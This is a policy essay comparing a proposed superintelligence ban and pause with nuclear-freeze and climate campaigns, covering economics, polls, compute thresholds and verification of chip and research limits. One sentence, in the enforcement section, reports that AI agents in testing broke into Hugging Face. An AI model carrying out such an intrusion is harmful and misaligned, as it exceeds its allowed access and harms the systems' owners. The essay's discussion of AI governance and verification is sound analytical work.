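AI companies want to keep developing AI because customers already pay for their products and investors expect customers to pay much more. A ban would therefore leave some people worse off, now or later, and campaigners have to persuade those people or outvote them. Nuclear disarmament campaigners faced less of this problem than AI campaigners do, and climate campaigners have faced more.

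### Warheads, fuel and software

Governments were the only customers for nuclear weapons, so Forsberg could present the freeze as a way to save money. In her 1980 text, she estimated that it would save the United States and the Soviet Union at least $100 billion each over the decade, which they could spend on tax cuts, public services or renewable energy. But some people stood to lose. The B-1 bomber, which the Reagan administration revived in 1981, had subcontractors in 48 states, which gave most senators a reason to protect it. Many voters also valued the weapons as protection, and replacing them with conventional forces might have been expensive. Eisenhower had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly to avoid paying for enough troops and tanks to match the Soviet army.

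Fossil fuels, like AI, bring immediate benefits, and almost everyone gets them every day. They supplied about 80 percent of the world's primary energy in 2024 according to the International Energy Agency and about 86 percent according to the Energy Institute, mainly because the two count firewood and other biomass differently. When France planned to raise fuel taxes in 2018, drivers in yellow vests blocked roads across the country, and the government dropped the increase within weeks.

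AI is also still a much smaller business than oil and gas. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both figures project recent sales over a full year, and nobody outside the companies has audited them. Together they come to about $135 billion, or 4 percent of the oil and gas industry's average annual revenue since 2018, which the International Energy Agency estimates at $3.5 trillion.

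Revenue understates how much users benefit, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Business adoption is easier to track. The Census Bureau regularly asks US firms whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed the results in August 2026. McKinsey asked companies about AI agents for *The state of AI in 2026*, and Tom's Hardware published a tally of the largest technology companies' investment plans.

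| Measure | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users per week, October 2025 | 800 million | OpenAI's own count |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources, unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, unaudited |
| US firms using AI | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier | Census Bureau survey |
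| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier | McKinsey survey |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Company plans after first-quarter results |

Much of this use has not yet increased output. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent while the use of agents spread. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied programmers, who were among the earliest heavy users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

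Investors in AI expect sales to grow well beyond their present level. Four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, roughly two-thirds of the $1.1 trillion that the International Energy Agency expected the world to invest in oil, gas and coal in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 20 times its reported annual revenue. Investors paying that price must expect its sales to multiply. A ban on superintelligence could erase part of the value of shareholders' investments, including those of people whose pension funds hold technology stocks, even though it would take no product away from anyone.

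### Benefits nobody has yet

A permanent ban would mostly deprive people of future benefits, and the most attractive of these are in medicine. In October 2024 Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Even Casar, while presenting his bill, spoke hopefully of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs," Roll Call reported, and stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

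*Notes from the other existential risk* lists the benefits of AI among several differences from the climate case. It points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's benefits are large and its builders are actively pursuing them. That makes restraint far harder to justify than anything climate campaigners had to argue for.

Coal and oil were already heating homes and running hospitals when campaigners asked people to stop burning them, whereas the cures promised from superintelligence are still in the future. People generally resist losing what they have more fiercely than they resist missing a gain of the same size. Drivers know what a fuel tax costs them, but a patient whose disease a superintelligence might cure in 2040 probably doesn't know it yet and is unlikely to protest against a ban. Investors and governments give future benefits more weight because they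 plan around them, and they have better access to legislators than patients do.

The moral harm of waiting could still be enormous. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or 0.37 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. On this crude count, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.37 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is 10 percent, and that a year of safety research would cut it to 9 percent, should want the delay.

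A permanent ban is harder to justify because the deaths from waiting add up every year. After 50 years they would reach 1.5 billion, and the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 18 percentage points to offset them. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, for people alive today, building it is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them. Many ban advocates would reply that the count leaves out people not yet born, who would lose everything in an extinction but comparatively little from a long wait.

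Some critics of the Sanders-Casar bill are divided over this difference between a delay and a permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. But he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. The Superintelligence Statement would meet his objection to permanence, because it names conditions for lifting its prohibition.

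### What the pause would do to existing products

Unlike the ban, the bill's pause would cover the kind of AI people use today. On September 3, Sanders and Casar described it simply as a pause on "advanced AI development." That afternoon, a popular AI commentator posted on X that all AI development in the United States would stop. When Marcus wrote about the bill, this post had 309,000 views and Sanders's announcement had 111,000. Many people therefore first heard of the bill through a version that greatly exaggerated what people would lose.

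The threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Stan traces to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, determines which systems count. Anyone can check a model against it if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learned from). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

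DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is well below it. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Training operations | Would the pause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶, estimated | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
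| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵, estimated | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| ESM3, for designing proteins (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | About 10²⁴ | No |
| AlphaFold 2, for predicting protein shapes (DeepMind, 2020) | About 3 × 10²¹, estimated | No |

The estimates come from Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of their current flagships, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but both models are almost certainly above the pause's compute threshold, because GPT-4 was above it three years earlier. The pause would therefore cover the best-known American chatbots but not some capable models that anyone can download.

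The bill would stop further training of models already on sale, but people could still use them. A law firm that uses Claude to summarize contracts, for example, could keep doing so. Tom's Guide said that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot and that consumers would likely get more powerful ones more slowly.

Because the pause forbids modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, businesses could no longer train one on their own data. Unless the rules made an exception, developers also could not retrain a model to fix a newly discovered fault, even though the law is meant to improve safety. The models' knowledge would slowly go out of date, although this would matter less for models that can search the web. When the pause ended, according to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. A company that failed to get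 one could presumably lose the right to sell its existing products.

How much users minded would depend on how long the department took to hire its staff and write its rules. A delay of a few months would resemble an ordinary gap between releases. If it took years, users would see foreign companies offering better products and start to count the pause as a loss.

Sanders's March bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would also affect current services, but by restricting data centers. It has no compute threshold and would stop construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI at scale. It would also cover sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or very dense server racks, apparently even if they did no AI work. Existing models would stay legal, but companies would struggle to serve more customers and might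 ration access or raise prices.

### Is there a solar panel for AI?

Cheap solar and wind power made climate campaigners' demands easier to meet. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2024 produced electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil fuel alternative. A household can switch from coal power to solar without noticing, because the electricity is the same. Governments that once had to ask voters for a sacrifice could instead offer lower bills and factory jobs. China, which resisted binding targets for years, now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*.

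People who oppose superintelligence often suggest that narrow AI, built for one kind of task, could do the same for their cause. The best example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. DeepMind used it to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins and released them for free, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training AlphaFold 2 took less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger the pause. Training ESM3, a larger model that designs new proteins, took about a tenth of that threshold. A government could set the threshold where Sanders and Casar did with almost no effect on protein prediction or design.

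But general models have begun to do science too. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the others might contain errors. A pause would keep models like this from the public, and no narrow system offers the same range. In medicine, the loss is harder to judge. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and trials take years no matter how well the drug was designed. If trials are the main obstacle, relying on narrow AI would sacrifice less than it seems, because drugs designed by a superintelligence would need trials too.

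Current general models are a better substitute for more advanced AI than campaigners usually claim, at least for ordinary business. The figures from McKinsey and MIT Sloan suggest that companies have not yet learned to turn the AI they have into profit or finished products. They could spend years adapting to existing models, as factory owners spent decades reorganizing their plants around electric motors. A firm that has not reorganized its work around AI gains little from a more capable model.

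The comparison with solar power fails when buyers want superior capability. An electric utility doesn't care whether a kilowatt-hour came from coal, but a government that wants to be ahead of China won't accept a weaker system just because it handles paperwork well. Neither will an investor who has paid for a company that might automate most jobs. Unlike solar panels, a general model offered as a substitute gets closer to what the ban forbids as it improves, so at some point its development would have to stop too. Narrow tools are less prone to this problem, although a model that designs proteins can be dangerous in its own way.

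### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they would support a pause in advanced AI development, as most supported the nuclear freeze. However, pollsters asked different questions about the two policies and seldom mentioned what either would cost.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question, in short | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | *New York Times* and CBS News, US adults | A US-Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons | 72% | About 20% |
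| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, about 2,400 US adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or never | 64% | 5% preferred fast, unregulated development |
| Fall 2026 | CNBC, registered voters | A pause on advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% | 32% |

Small changes in wording affect poll results. In the same month as Rethink Priorities' poll, YouGov asked several versions of a question about a pause and found 58 to 61 percent in favor. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who never want it, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, so independent confirmation would be useful. The 52 percent found in 2026 is only one point higher than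 Rethink Priorities' 2023 result, but the two polls differ too much to show a trend.

Support for a nuclear freeze fell when pollsters mentioned a drawback. When the 1982 survey also asked people to suppose that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, around 60 percent opposed it. California's freeze proposition passed that November with only 52 percent of the vote, after the Reagan administration had campaigned against it. Two years later, most voters still told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but they did not choose a president on that basis. Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who endorsed it.

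Support for climate policy also shrinks as the cost to households rises. In November 2018 the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked Americans whether they would pay a monthly fee on their electricity bill to fight climate change. Fifty-seven percent said they would pay $1 a month, but only 23 percent would pay $40.

Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans want AI safety rules even if development slows, but a slowdown is a mild burden that falls on companies. In the same research, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two majorities must overlap heavily, so many people apparently want both caution and the lead, as people in 1982 wanted both a freeze and parity. A pause that bound only American companies would force them to choose. Roll Call reported that people in the technology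 industry have already raised this objection with Casar, resisting a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

A good poll would ask whether people would still want a pause if it meant that China caught up, their retirement savings fell by a tenth, or a new cancer drug came five years later. Until someone runs such a poll, legislators have reason to doubt that a bare majority for a pause would hold once people considered these consequences.

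### Allies with other grievances

Most people worry about AI for reasons other than extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent named job loss and only 27 percent named AI going rogue, the least common concern. Its author also attended a UN meeting on AI governance, where a call to action about children drew the loudest applause. The essay advises AI campaigners to talk about such everyday concerns, because climate campaigners spent years treating them as a distraction and learned late that these concerns were what moved people.

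Sanders already wants to halt data center construction, and his bill to do so opens with ten examples of what industry leaders and experts have said or done. Six concern jobs, and only Hinton's mentions the chance that AI will "wipe us out." Before construction could resume, Congress would have to guarantee that the government reviewed AI products before release. It would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth, protect electricity customers and the climate, let communities reject a data center, forbid subsidies and require union jobs. Each condition gives another group a reason to support the bill, but also gives more legislators a reason to vote against it.

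Opposition to data centers has attracted a broad coalition. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose them. More than 200 advocacy groups have urged federal leaders to intervene, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. The article also cites an analysis showing that power costs rose by 267 percent over five years in some areas with many data centers. The Center for Biological Diversity warned in a report that data centers could use up nearly half of the emissions allowed under US climate targets for the power sector.

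Such allies are more useful to a campaign when giving them what they want also advances its goal. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign recruited people who cared more about asthma or electricity bills than about the climate, and closing a coal plant satisfied them as well as the climate activists. By the campaign's own count, more than 300 American coal plants have closed or agreed to close since 2010, though cheap natural gas was a major cause.

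With AI, most of these groups could get what they want without any limit on superintelligence. Parents worried about chatbots that befriend teenagers want age checks and liability, and those chatbots can run on small models. Workers object to products already on sale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI caused this gap, it did so through today's models, which would remain available under either the ban or the pause.

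Data center opponents could also settle for less than a ban. According to Landes, the companies have already signed a voluntary White House pledge covering power supply and infrastructure costs. Landes thinks the backlash gives lawmakers leverage over where data centers go and what taxes they pay, but does not create a consensus for banning frontier models. If the companies kept their promises and electricity bills stopped rising, many of these opponents would have no reason to stay allied with the ban campaign.

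Data center opponents are probably the group most useful to a ban, because a ban would also need to limit data centers. Training a very large model takes a great deal of hardware and power, so a town that rejects a data center over noise slows AI development, whatever its residents think about superintelligence. The effect is small as long as the developer can build in the next county or another country. Sanders's bill tries to keep developers from building abroad by forbidding exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which at present would mean nearly all of them.

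## Separating forbidden from permitted work, and checking it

To enforce a ban on superintelligence that spared chatbots and protein models, officials would have to tell forbidden work from permitted work and detect forbidden work done in secret. Large data centers are hard to hide, so critics overstate the problem when they say, as they often do, that neither is possible with AI. Their claim is closer to true for research, which a lasting ban would also have to restrict.

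### Reactors, boilers and chips

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual use, but nuclear material comes in grades that instruments can tell apart. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power plants run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that bomb-makers want more than 90 percent. An ordinary power plant has no use for material that pure, so a country that makes it would need to explain why.

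The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on this difference. Members without nuclear weapons may build reactors, but in return must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Some of them feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states eased that fear by accepting inspections at their own commercial plants, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

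Equipment is harder to sort into permitted and forbidden than material is. By the time an enrichment plant has enriched uranium to 5 percent, it has done most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, and as Baker points out, its operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to do the rest. India, which never joined the treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. The treaty deals with this problem by letting countries keep the equipment and tracking the nuclear material that goes through it.

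Regulators don't have to separate harmful uses of fossil fuels from harmless ones, because ordinary use causes the harm. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether in a hospital boiler or a private jet. A government may decide that the hospital matters more, but inspectors don't have to work out what the fuel was really for.

Forbidden and permitted work are harder to separate in AI than with uranium, which can be sorted by grade, or coal, which is simple to identify. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train the next model, and a training method that makes a better coding assistant may also make a better general reasoner. The same model that finds security flaws for a company to repair can find them for an attacker.

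Ban advocates also think AI becomes dangerous earlier in its development than a bomb does. Enriched uranium cannot destroy a city until someone builds a weapon and sets it off. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, which supports the advocates' view. Scher and colleagues want governments to step in before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterward they would also have to control every use of it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons but not to build them.

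The MIRI draft treaty copies the nuclear bargain. Members could own and run AI chips under supervision, and non-members could not buy them. Hatz describes a similar plan by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace," after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. It would share AI's benefits with countries that regulated the technology and restrict supplies to those that stayed out. Either version offers members less than the nuclear bargain did. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still get as much electricity from its reactors, but members of an AI treaty would give up better models, which are what many of them wanted the chips for.

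### What inspectors can observe

Nuclear inspectors mostly use simple methods. Baker describes them counting containers, measuring missiles and tipping cans of material to judge the weight. Between visits, the IAEA relies on equipment it leaves behind, including more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. To monitor missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union at first used only satellites, because Soviet negotiators thought inspectors would spy. By 1987 the two countries had agreed to let each other's monitors live beside a missile plant and check large vehicles leaving it.

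An international network of about 300 stations monitors the ground for tremors from nuclear tests and the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Measuring the size of an explosion is harder than detecting one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990. In the meantime, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and seismologists argued over how to estimate an explosion's size from its tremors. Some of them took measurements near the Soviet test site in 1986.

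A limit on training would lead to similar arguments, since chips can do the same calculation at different levels of numerical precision. Under the draft treaty, developers would count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number at standard 16-bit precision, whichever was higher.

Climate agreements rely largely on emissions figures that governments calculate themselves, from the amount of fuel people burn and its carbon content. Outside experts review the results under the Paris Agreement, but they have no right to search a power plant. The figures can be badly wrong; in 2015 China released revised statistics showing that in some years it had burned up to 17 percent more coal than it had reported. Satellites provide a partial check, since they can spot large methane leaks and estimate the carbon dioxide from some big power stations.

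Air measurements have also exposed cheating on a related agreement. Countries had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. In 2018 American scientists noticed that it was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly, and a year later another team traced roughly half of the new emissions to eastern China.

Training a model releases nothing into the air that would spread around the world, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which need a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors could therefore track the chips from the factory, count them where they are installed, measure the power they draw, and examine the code and data of any training run that a developer declares. These checks work best on large projects that their owners disclose.

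### Sixty years of nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. Baker reviewed how well governments have verified promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system for verifying each has had no known major failure. In about 50 years, no country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the IAEA's standard inspections.

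Weaker inspection systems missed whole facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear sites while under the standard inspections, which covered only the places a country had declared. Iraq came close to a bomb by the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and swab surfaces for stray nuclear particles. Afina and Lewis call the agency "extraordinarily successful" and treat Iraq as the one exception. Baker lists more exceptions, though each weapons program among them ended or was discovered before it produced a bomb.

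The stronger system has a good record but has been tested very few times. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program with an Additional Protocol in force, and inspectors did find traces of undeclared work there. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements had anything undeclared. The IAEA also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

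Baker thinks that treaties on large-scale AI training would face problems no worse than the ones nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that governments prepare. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing trade or military secrets. They would also need an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close when that became politically possible, just as each of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one. The cost seems affordable too. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost a similar amount or less.

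Governments strengthened nuclear inspections after Iraq's secret program exposed a gap in them. They had time to learn from that failure because Iraq was years from threatening the whole world. But if a single hidden superintelligence project could end in catastrophe, governments might not get a chance to fix a weak first system. At declared nuclear sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. Those odds are probably enough to deter a government that fears being caught, but they are much less reassuring to someone who thinks one miss would be fatal.

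### Chips as the controlled ingredient

The nuclear system works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such ingredient. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese firms may eventually make equivalents. Better algorithms can also make up for fewer chips, and people can copy knowledge without limit. The essay describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

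Scher and colleagues reply that few industries are as concentrated as AI chip production. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory the chips need. Inspectors could watch these few factories and track each new chip to the building where it is installed. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty, much as it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States.

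The contrast with uranium is also weaker than AI Frontiers suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the ability to enrich it has been scarce. That ability spread too, after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The system of nuclear controls survived the leak, though enforcing it became harder. Chips are even easier for inspectors in one respect, because owners usually replace them after a few years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock stays useful practically indefinitely.

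But the AI Frontiers essay is right that the concentration will not last by itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip industry. To preserve the bottleneck, their draft would require American and Chinese consent before anyone sold chipmaking equipment to another member, and would set a presumption against any sale to non-members. The longer governments wait, the more factories they will have to watch and the more chips they will have to find. Export controls can at least delay the spread of chipmaking, as the essay accepts.

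AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons matter because a country either has them or does not, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. That is a good reason not to model all AI policy on nuclear policy. It is a weaker argument against a ban on superintelligence, because the essay says superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although it considers the idea unproven.

### Sixteen chips

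Scher and colleagues chose their limits so that anyone who escaped inspection would have too few chips to do much harm. The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would allow approved exceptions, for example in medicine or self-driving cars. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10²² would need no approval.

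By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the upper limit, and people have downloaded many of them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of old models.

The limit on hardware makes these numbers enforceable. It is measured in Nvidia H100s, chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Within 120 days, every connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Companies could keep their large data centers, but the owner of a smaller set above the limit might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely.

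The time a training run would take on 16 unmonitored chips is the number of operations it requires divided by the number the chips perform per second. Chips reach only part of their top speed in practice. If each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40 percent of it, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²² operations would then take about 18 days, and one of 10²⁴ would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent and a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic, which cuts the times to about a week and two years.

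| H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How easily authorities could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The times assume 40 percent of top speed at every size, which is generous for the largest sets.

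The rules are weakest in the middle of the table. A thousand hidden chips could complete a training run of the forbidden size in a month, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find them. They also expect sets of just over 16 chips to be hard to find, and chose 16 as the limit partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. The rule for old models is also loose. Sixteen chips can perform 10²³ operations in about six months, so their owner could pass that limit without ever being monitored.

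Running a thousand chips for a month would not produce a superintelligence with 2025 methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10²⁴ operations is about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and that model is no threat to humanity. The treaty's limits leave a wide margin, so it could withstand some cheating as long as that margin lasted.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger (3³) would have when governments set the limit. If the yearly gain were sixfold, it would match a run 216 times larger (6³).

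| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of 10²⁴ operations after three years, in operations at the start | Time for 16 H100s to match the original 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 8 days |

At the threefold rate, a legal run in the third year would match one large enough today to trigger the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. An unmonitored owner of 16 chips would need only about two months to do what the treaty was meant to make them spend five years on.

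Officials could respond by lowering the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes doing this through a panel of experts. The panel would meet regularly to revise the threshold, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of training. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. The MIRI draft would allow even faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous.

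Revising the limit on unmonitored chips works for a few years at most. Governments would have to cut it from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to less than one after three, to offset a threefold yearly gain. They would then have to monitor single chips, and later ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also jump well above its average rate. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to about two years of normal progress. A jump like that could, without warning, leave inspectors enforcing a limit that no longer restricted much.

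Nuclear inspectors have had an easier job because physics sets their thresholds. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since disclosed that 4 can be enough. Critics say the IAEA's working figure of 8 is too high, but the amount a bomb needs has changed little in eighty years. Enrichment became easier to hide as centrifuges replaced huge plants that used many times more electricity. But that change took decades and did not remove the need for uranium, whereas better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

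### Policing research

A lasting limit on training therefore needs a limit on research, and Scher and colleagues include one reluctantly. Their draft restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. A new office would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would stay legal unless it improved general ability.

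That boundary would be hard to draw. A method that helps a medical model learn from fewer examples might help any model do so, and its inventor might not know whether it does until they try it. For runs above 10²² operations, the draft allows only techniques on an approved list, which avoids case-by-case judgment. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would also learn that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

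Governments would have to monitor researchers to catch the rest. The United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of where they were employed and place auditors in organizations they considered risky. Member countries would have to punish violations severely enough to deter them, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field.

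The permission rule covers more ordinary science than one might expect from its numbers. A run of 10²² operations takes one H100 about 7,000 hours, which would cost between $14,000 and $21,000 at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025. A university group could pay for that with a modest grant, but it would need American and Chinese officials to approve the experiment in person. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen outside the rule, but the protein-design model ESM3 was roughly at the size where the outright prohibition begins, and its developers would have needed an exception if it exceeded that size.

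Governments have tried to control knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. Until 1996 the United States also controlled strong encryption as a weapon. In 1995 the programmer Phil Zimmermann got around the rules by publishing his encryption software as a printed book, which people abroad could buy and scan.

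These cases suggest that secrecy laws slow the spread of ideas more than they stop it. That has been enough for nuclear weapons, because readers of *The Progressive* still had no plutonium. An AI ban would need such laws to be more effective, since a good enough idea could make most of the chips unnecessary. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with common hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. They hope that most scientists would obey the law and go where the funding is, as many Soviet weapons scientists did after 1994, when an international center began paying them to do peaceful research.

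This is one of the biggest differences from the older movements. Climate campaigners wanted more energy research because it made their goal cheaper to reach. The nuclear freeze would have stopped the superpowers from testing and building new weapons, but it did not require anyone to monitor physicists' careers. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse such powers, but answer that a few people in control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. That argument will persuade only those who already expect someone to build one soon.

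### Watching the chips at work

Even in a declared data center, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Researchers have made progress on this since 2025, mostly in theory and early experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features inside the chip, another taps the cables between chips, and a third measures things such as power from outside. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and spying.

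Baker and colleagues believe that each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. For now, they expect that determined governments could get around the three technical ones. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal those insiders are. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could become an early version of these methods, although the companies invited them and could presumably ask them to leave.

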